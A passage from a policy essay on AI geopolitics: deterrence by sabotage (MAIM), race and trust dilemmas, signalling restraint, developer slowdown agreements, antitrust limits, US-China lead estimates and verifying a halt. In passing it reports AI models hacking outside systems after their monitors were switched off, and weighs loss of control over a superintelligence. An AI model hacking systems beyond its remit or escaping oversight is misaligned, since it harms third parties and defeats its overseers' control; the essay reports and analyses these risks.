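- **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often.
- **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- **Physical attacks.** Missiles destroy the data centre or its power supply.
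- **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Covert sabotage is attractive because training runs often go wrong for no clear reason, so the victim's engineers may blame bad luck. Protection is also expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could attack it during construction. The researchers want governments to agree not to build such facilities. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable.

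For this to work, each side has to know what the other is building. Stopping thousands of AI systems from designing their successors without human help might be worth a war, and stopping a consumer chatbot isn't, but the data centres running them could look the same from a satellite. Hendrycks and colleagues propose spying, inspections, and AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

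AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress towards superintelligence. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Governments could also miss real progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had relied more on better methods than on enormous data centres. Research is spread among many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come before analysts had understood the warning signs. Spying would add to the suspicion, because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can usually steal from it too.

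Bad information could even cause the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. If Sarvia's generals think Dunmore's government is about to attack their project, they have a reason to attack first. They could easily mistake an accident like the Hugging Face break-in for deliberate sabotage and conclude that an attack is coming.

Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, note that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep trying. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, thinks AI might improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

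In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months or years. They also argue that a threat can be useful without stopping a project entirely, because a developer that expects sabotage if it lets AI run its research may choose a safer method. They don't think the threat has to be precise, either. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how severe the attack would have to be.

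Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in about 2010. Iran replaced them and eventually enriched far more uranium than before, and the United States resorted to bombing in 2025. Sabotage gained some time but didn't persuade Iran to give up, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear missiles to fire back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became resistant to hacking, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

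Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, which is almost the opposite of keeping data centres vulnerable. Their proposal is partly modelled on Cold War measures that helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry. If an attack would achieve little, states have less reason to launch one in a panic. But a resilient project is also hard to stop when its owners are being reckless.

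Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to last only for some years, until governments can verify each other's conduct more reliably. That is a reasonable ambition. But MAIM wouldn't give Dunmore's government control over Sarvia's system. The government might be able to stop Friday's launch, but Sarvia could have sabotaged Dunmore's project long before, for the same reasons.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

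Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs of those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would provide a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The most immediate danger is war, since a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. If the project survived, its makers might lose control of the AI. A system able to defeat every army on earth would be just as dangerous to the country that built it, and to get that far ahead it would probably have to improve too fast for safety work to keep up. Even if the makers kept control, an American victory could end American democracy, because the few people in charge would have the same advantage over Congress as over China.

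Katzke and Futerman describe three ways a state could race to build superintelligence without provoking an attack, each with a drawback. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader might keep its project secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres and their electricity use. Or rivals might believe they could win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety.

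This creates a problem for chip controls, because the better they work, the less hope China has of winning and the more reason it has to attack. China might also be more tempted to seize Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Good security has a similar drawback. It protects Dunmore's lead by stopping Sarvia from stealing the model, but it also makes a missile attack more attractive to Sarvia.

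Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it believes there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

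The result depends heavily on how much a government values being the sole winner. If it thinks victory is worth 12 points instead of 2, it should race no matter what its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the figure low because they expect war, loss of control or the end of democracy to spoil the victory. A president who believes that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" may expect none of these. Their argument is strong for people who share its assumptions about survival and danger, but it may not persuade someone who wants to dominate the world and is confident of controlling the AI.

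Rendall and colleagues also name three risks, but slightly different ones: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. They add several ways a war could start. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might think it was stronger. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its weapons. Governments might also hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time, and weaker states that were falling behind would be most tempted to do so.

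They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack in advance. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over an apparently harmless computer project. They think this could change if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. There is some historical support for their caution, since American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test its first bomb in 1964. If the United States wouldn't bomb China before it had nuclear weapons, it would presumably be more reluctant now. China has similar reasons to avoid bombing the United States, so either country seems much more likely to hack the other's project than to bomb it.

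Rendall and colleagues also address the best safety argument for racing, which Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He argued that a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment and then negotiate from strength. They reply that this assumes China would neither attack nor refuse the terms, and that Washington would use the time to work on safety. In their view, the current administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

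They doubt that China is racing at all, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. Zhipu's plans show that at least one Chinese company wants to automate AI research, but that is some way from a national project to dominate the world.

### Convincing a rival that it is safe

If fear of domination could start a war, the leading state has a selfish reason to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them (threaten their survival as states) even if it could.

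They see two main obstacles. A penalty that matters to a country today may be trivial after AI has made it enormously rich and powerful. A country's intentions can also change, because voters can elect a new president and great power might corrupt the old one. Patell and Guest go through four kinds of costly signal, which is an action expensive enough to make a promise more believable:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
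|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that stakes its reputation | A state that dominates everyone may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive state would pay too |
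| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets left with a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 points. If it has to give up 20 points now to look peaceful, it will do so, wait until it is strong enough, and still end up 80 ahead. A peaceful government would give up the same 20, so Sarvia can't tell the two apart. A penalty of 30 for breaking the promise wouldn't deter the aggressive government either. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty has to be at least as large as the value of domination. Then even an aggressive government keeps its word, and Sarvia doesn't need to know which kind it is dealing with.

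The leader could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Refusals are still too fragile to guarantee anything. Sarvia would also have to believe the leader had no second, secret system. Even a research system that looks harmless could invent something that becomes a weapon, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse.

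Some weaker measures could begin soon. Diplomats could keep explaining what the country wants from AI. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could pass a law giving itself a say before any first strike. The law would need careful wording, because an AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. One earlier bill might not have covered such an attack, since it applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week.

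The proposal about models would probably meet resistance from the Pentagon, as Anthropic's two limits on Claude did.

Patell and Guest label three further mechanisms speculative, and they introduce foreclosure guarantees as a more speculative option too. All three would require new technical work and lie far outside normal security policy:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could destroy them.
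- **Active shields.** These are weapons that physically can't carry out a first strike. A missile might disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace, for example. That is easier than building one that can judge who started a war, but such weapons would reassure nobody unless they made up a large part of the arsenal.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger damage to the attacker's own assets, such as a power cut at its military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous.

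The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a rough precedent for automatic degradation. Under the deal, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China rejected the result. A punishment that other governments must enforce is weaker than one built into a machine. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and they aren't sure it should.

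They are more hopeful about ordinary uncertainty. Suppose Sarvia's generals see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that Dunmore's government will get it, and a 50% chance that it would then trample Sarvia. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If modest measures reduce the last figure to 20%, the combined chance falls to 5%. If the generals would start a war at 10%, those measures have prevented one, even though Sarvia still doesn't trust Dunmore's government very much.

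## What agreements among developers can do while a rival stays outside

Dunmore and its domestic competitors could also agree to slow down, without threatening Sarvia or asking it for anything. This would give their engineers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. But Sarvia would not be part of the agreement, and the more the companies slowed, the sooner it could overtake them.

In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company feared a late race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

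The promise doesn't exclude foreign projects, but it is hard to see how it could cover a hostile state's project. Suppose Sarvia's laboratory is close to success and has better monitors than Dunmore's, but Sarvia's government plans to use the system to hunt dissidents. The laboratory is safety-conscious, but Dunmore wouldn't call it value-aligned. Even if Dunmore did, its own government could forbid it to help. In June 2026 the US government wouldn't let even Anthropic's foreign employees use the company's best models. Dunmore could stop competing without helping, but its domestic competitors would keep racing Sarvia.

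The promise is also weak for domestic competitors. OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor meets the conditions, and it would lose most of its business by admitting that one does. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company and had one of the best models in the world for much of 2026, yet OpenAI kept competing with it.

### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei asked for less than OpenAI had promised. Companies would keep competing and training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He set out three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order.

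First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Without them, outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had slowed down. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work.

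Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic. An evaluator may also depend on the company for money. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset Anthropic.

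Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests how this might work. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

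Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of ambition for such agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Even if the American companies all agreed on a speed of AI development, Chinese progress would determine how long they could keep to it. According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

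### The competition-law obstacle

American companies may not be allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds as illegal without considering their benefits. For example, three bakeries that agreed to bake half as many loaves could not defend the agreement by arguing that people eat too much bread. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might also treat an agreement to improve AI more slowly as competitors restricting output. A safety argument would then be unlikely to make the agreement legal.

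The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and said that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Companies have more freedom if each sets its own timetable. They can do safety research together, which a federal law on joint research partly protects, and a company can give evaluators access without consulting its competitors. For stronger measures, Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the competition rules.

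In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, because established companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones can't. The suspicion is reasonable, since executives who may lawfully meet to slow down research could also use the meetings to protect their profits. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid this problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything, though smaller ones might still struggle to comply.

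OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with another company and help it instead could also conflict with antitrust law, because an agreement to do that is close to what the Sherman Act exists to prevent. Whatever Congress or the courts allow American companies to do, DeepSeek can keep developing AI at full speed.

### The replies

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Admitting evaluators is a real concession, and a much larger one than supporting joint limits while the law prevented the companies from adopting them.

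According to Mint, Trump called the proposal a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that "whoever wins AI wins". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics who fear a cartel would answer that the leaders expect the rules to bankrupt other companies.

Beijing warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, went further and called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. This reaction was predictable, since the plan combined an appeal for cooperation with tighter limits on chips for China. Neither response included a Chinese promise to slow down, and the American president had refused to do so.

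### The White House Accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that it asks of developers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
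2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

These layers address much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI left its monitors off and an early warning didn't reach the people who needed it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously.

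But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it likes. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the White House but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times.

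The politicians and the companies also disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The four layers don't require anyone to slow down, so they give the engineers no extra time. The lack of such a requirement probably made the accord easier for Trump to sign, since better audits don't obviously give China a chance to catch up.

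### What one company can do alone

In the safety policy it published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training wouldn't help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Time* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

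The change makes some sense, because if a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the first superintelligence. But every developer can make this argument about every other, and then nobody stops. A company slightly behind can also always say it doesn't meet the condition of being ahead.

Anthropic did slow down a little. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

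In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model-based estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5% of the delay's length. The estimate is plausible for one company's pause, because other developers keep working and Anthropic's own researchers can prepare for January during it.

The delay could still be useful despite this estimate. If the engineers use the six weeks to fix a weakness that a Sarvian spy could have exploited, that may matter more than when AI reaches a given level of ability. Other companies might also copy the delay. But for now one company has made a sacrifice to give the world two or three days, which helps to explain why Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for a law. It would cover every American frontier developer, put evaluators inside the companies,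 and set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could under his proposal block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its sale.

### How far ahead the American developers are

A law like that would slow the American companies together, and then their lead over China would matter a great deal. One of the most quoted estimates of that lead is 4.4 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based it on METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working hours, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models managed tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and the best open-weight models reached the same level about 4.4 months later.

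Mozilla compared closed American models with the best open-weight models from any country, though headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* make the result sound like the gap between two countries. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a useful guide to that gap, but a Chinese developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't published. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

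Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a simpler method. It finds the first day on which a public closed model scored as well on a broad index as a given open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

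Most other estimates are higher. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In May, the American government estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The lead also depends on the task. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% in a test of building attacks on a web browser, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

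Stanford University's AI Index came to a very different conclusion. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, it found that the gap between the US and China has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. But a small difference in scores can take months to close. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only about 8% below the leading American model, but an American model had reached Kimi's score three months earlier.

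A gap of three to eight months therefore seems a fair estimate for public models. These estimates can't include unreleased models. Each month of the gap may also represent more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi about six months behind in the summer, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

### How long a lead lasts when the leaders slow down

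Suppose Dunmore and the other developers in its country are 4.4 months ahead of Sarvia, and both sides are advancing at the same pace. If the leaders then halve their pace and Sarvia doesn't slow down, Sarvia gains half a month of progress on them every month, so the lead lasts 4.4 ÷ 0.5 = 8.8 months.

Now suppose half of Sarvia's progress comes from following the leaders, by reading their papers, imitating their products and training on their models' answers. When the leaders halve their pace, this part of Sarvia's progress also slows by half, so Sarvia's overall pace falls to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The gap then shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, and the lead lasts 17.6 months.

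In general, the lead lasts *L* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) months, where *L* is the lead in months, *p* is the leaders' new pace as a share of their old one, and *f* is the share of the rival's progress that comes from following the leaders.

Slowing to half pace gives the leaders 4.4 extra months for safety, because they take 8.8 months to make 4.4 months of progress. If they slowed by only a tenth, the lead would last 44 months, but they would still gain just 4.4 extra months before Sarvia drew level. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *f*) months when the leaders work at a fraction *f* of full pace. The extra time is always *L* months, and slowing down more sharply only uses it up sooner. The table shows the results at half pace for leads across the range of current estimates.

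| Lead at the start | Lead lasts, if the rival doesn't follow | Extra safety time | Lead lasts, if half the rival's progress is following | Extra safety time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4.4 months | 8.8 months | 4.4 months | 17.6 months | 8.8 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 8 months | 32 months | 16 months |

The figures for a rival that follows the leaders probably overstate how long the lead would last, because they assume that Sarvia slows down as soon as the leaders do. Sarvia could still learn from everything the leaders had published before then. If it kept its full pace until it reached the point where they had slowed, it would get there in 4.4 months, and the leaders would then be only 2.2 months ahead. Closing that gap at a quarter of a month per month would take another 8.8 months, so the lead would last 13.2 months instead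 of 17.6.

The assumption that both sides start at the same pace matters even more. By Mozilla's calculation, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If Sarvia were advancing that much faster, it would overtake the leaders in under 11 months even if they didn't slow down. If they halved their pace and Sarvia didn't depend on them, it would overtake them in less than five months.

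But such trends rarely continue so neatly, and other measurements differ. In the spring, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted the American government's finding that the gap was widening with an independent index showing that it had stayed roughly constant.

Sarvia might also respond to the slowdown by spending more, since it would see a chance to win. The same accidents that made Dunmore slow down might instead frighten Sarvia's rulers. The calculation leaves out both reactions.

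### Whether slowing down hands power to China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everybody else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that inspections, tests before release and a duty to withdraw faulty models would make it very hard for American companies to compete in open-weight models, because a developer can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it.

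The argument about open-weight models is strong but limited, because leading in downloads gives a country influence over other countries' software, which is much less than control of a superintelligence. The argument about reaching superintelligence first is more serious, and the calculation partly supports it. If China advances independently and the United States slows down for long enough, China will overtake it.

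The usual reply is that much of China's progress depends on American progress. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close behind by using distillation and evading the chip controls. If so, American companies that race ahead also speed up their Chinese rivals, and would lose less by slowing down than Leavy fears.

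Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from following other developers, so the estimate of half is a guess, and a government that relied on it could be badly wrong. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, but nothing close to all of it, since Moonshot also built a much bigger model. Developers can also follow by using published research, which may matter as much as distillation.

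Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work. With a 4.4-month lead, American developers could gain a year before China caught up only if about 63% of Chinese progress came from following them, and two years only if about 82% did. Alternatively, they could start with a longer lead. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation.

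That would make the slowdown more feasible, but it might also make China less willing to join it. The New Indian Express describes a formal model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. The article criticizes Amodei's September essay for having three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing.

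The objection that slowing down helps China is weak for short delays. If every leading American developer paused for six weeks, they would use up about a third of a 4.4-month lead, and could spend the time fixing faults like those behind the Hugging Face attack. The objection is much stronger against a delay of a year or more. Unless China depends on American progress more than anyone has shown, American developers would lose their lead during a delay that long if China didn't slow down too.

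## How hostile states could be bound by agreement and checked

To delay for a year or more, the American developers would need China to slow down too, and each government would want to check that the other was keeping its word. The United States proposed something similar for the atomic bomb in 1946, when no other country had one.

### Who goes first

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan on June 14, 1946 for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Its inspectors could enter any country. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

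Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and work out inspections and penalties afterwards.

Each order made sense to the side that proposed it. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, then trust them to give them up later. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy their bombs and trust Stalin not to build any in a country that inspectors couldn't enter. Moscow also wanted to keep its veto because countries friendly to Washington had a majority at the United Nations. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its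 first bomb in August 1949.

Dunmore's government would face the same quarrel over who goes first. If it offers to stop training once Sarvia has let inspectors in, Sarvia has to show its data centres to a government that might bomb them, in return for a promise. If Dunmore stops first, Sarvia can use the time to catch up in secret.

A freeze also preserves the leader's advantage. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China could similarly object to an AI halt because stopping now would leave its developers several months behind.

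The two sides could reduce the problem by taking many small steps together. They might publish their numbers of AI chips on the same day, then each open one data centre, and only later limit training. If Sarvia cheated at the second stage, Dunmore's government would have lost little more than the secrets of one building. Until somebody builds a superintelligence, negotiators also have an advantage over Baruch, because neither side has one to give up.

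### When a state would accept a halt

The most ambitious agreement would be a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep one in place until development had scientific backing and strong public support. The Democratic US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote in November 2026 that Congress must "ban artificial superintelligence" and couldn't wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That month, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

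*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to answer the usual objection to a ban, that every state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It argues that this is false if losing control would be bad enough. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

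In a simplified example with invented numbers, racing alone wins Sarvia 10 points, which it keeps whatever happens next, but carries a 20% chance of losing control of the system, which would lose Sarvia *C* points. A halt by both sides is worth 0. Racing is therefore worth 10 − 0.2*C*, so Sarvia races if *C* is below 50 and prefers the halt if *C* is above 50. With these numbers, even a dictator who cared about nobody abroad would prefer the halt if he thought losing control was more than five times as bad as winning was good.

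That works only if Dunmore's country stops too. If it races anyway, Sarvia can expect its rival to dominate it, worth perhaps −10, and still faces the 20% risk, because an escaped system could harm Sarvia as well. With *C* at 60, stopping alone is worth −10 − 12 = −22. If Sarvia joins the race, it has an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points, which averages 0. If the extra haste raises the risk to 30%, racing is worth 0 − 18 = −18. Sarvia therefore races, even though both sides would be better off if both stopped. *C* would have to be above 100 for Sarvia to stop alone.

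A halt can also fail because one side doubts the danger. If Sarvia's generals think the risk is 5% rather than 20%, racing alone with *C* at 60 is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and they will cheat on any halt if they think they can get away with it. Dunmore's government might then achieve more by showing them evidence of the danger than by offering concessions. Beijing's apparent belief that runaway AI is still distant could be a bigger obstacle to a halt than Beijing's hostility.

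Roussel and colleagues include more variables. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, and they vary the leader's advantage, the winner's reward and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

For two equal states with little uncertainty and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give these results:

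| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe victory | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race |
| Above about 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put the cost well above 1.6, so in this model the main difficulty for them is trust. If the uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less tempting when it may gain nothing.

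States behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both sides paused or both raced. At a cost of 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. The follower joins the pause only when the cost rises above about 3.7. Sarvia, which is behind, would therefore need more convincing to pause than Dunmore's government.

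The model's assumptions favor a moratorium more than real conditions would. In the model, pausing removes all danger and a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. The model also has only two states, which choose once and agree about the cost. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications and expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to achieve.

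They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. More than 30,000 people signed a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, but the leading developers did not pause. A government can also found a safety institute without giving up anything it wants.

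### What inspectors would have to count

Even if two governments both preferred a halt, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Since there is no agreed test for superintelligence, inspectors can look instead for what a developer needs to build it: advanced chips, data centres to run them in, and very large training runs.

Few factories can make the best AI chips, so chip production is probably the easiest place to start checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests monitoring all of these factories and registering every powerful AI chip with an international body. Chips already in use are harder to count. Governments would have to declare them, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records.

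Those records have gaps. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power will come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Inspectors who counted only legally bought chips inside China would then miss almost two fifths of the total, though new American restrictions in November 2026 may reduce both shares.

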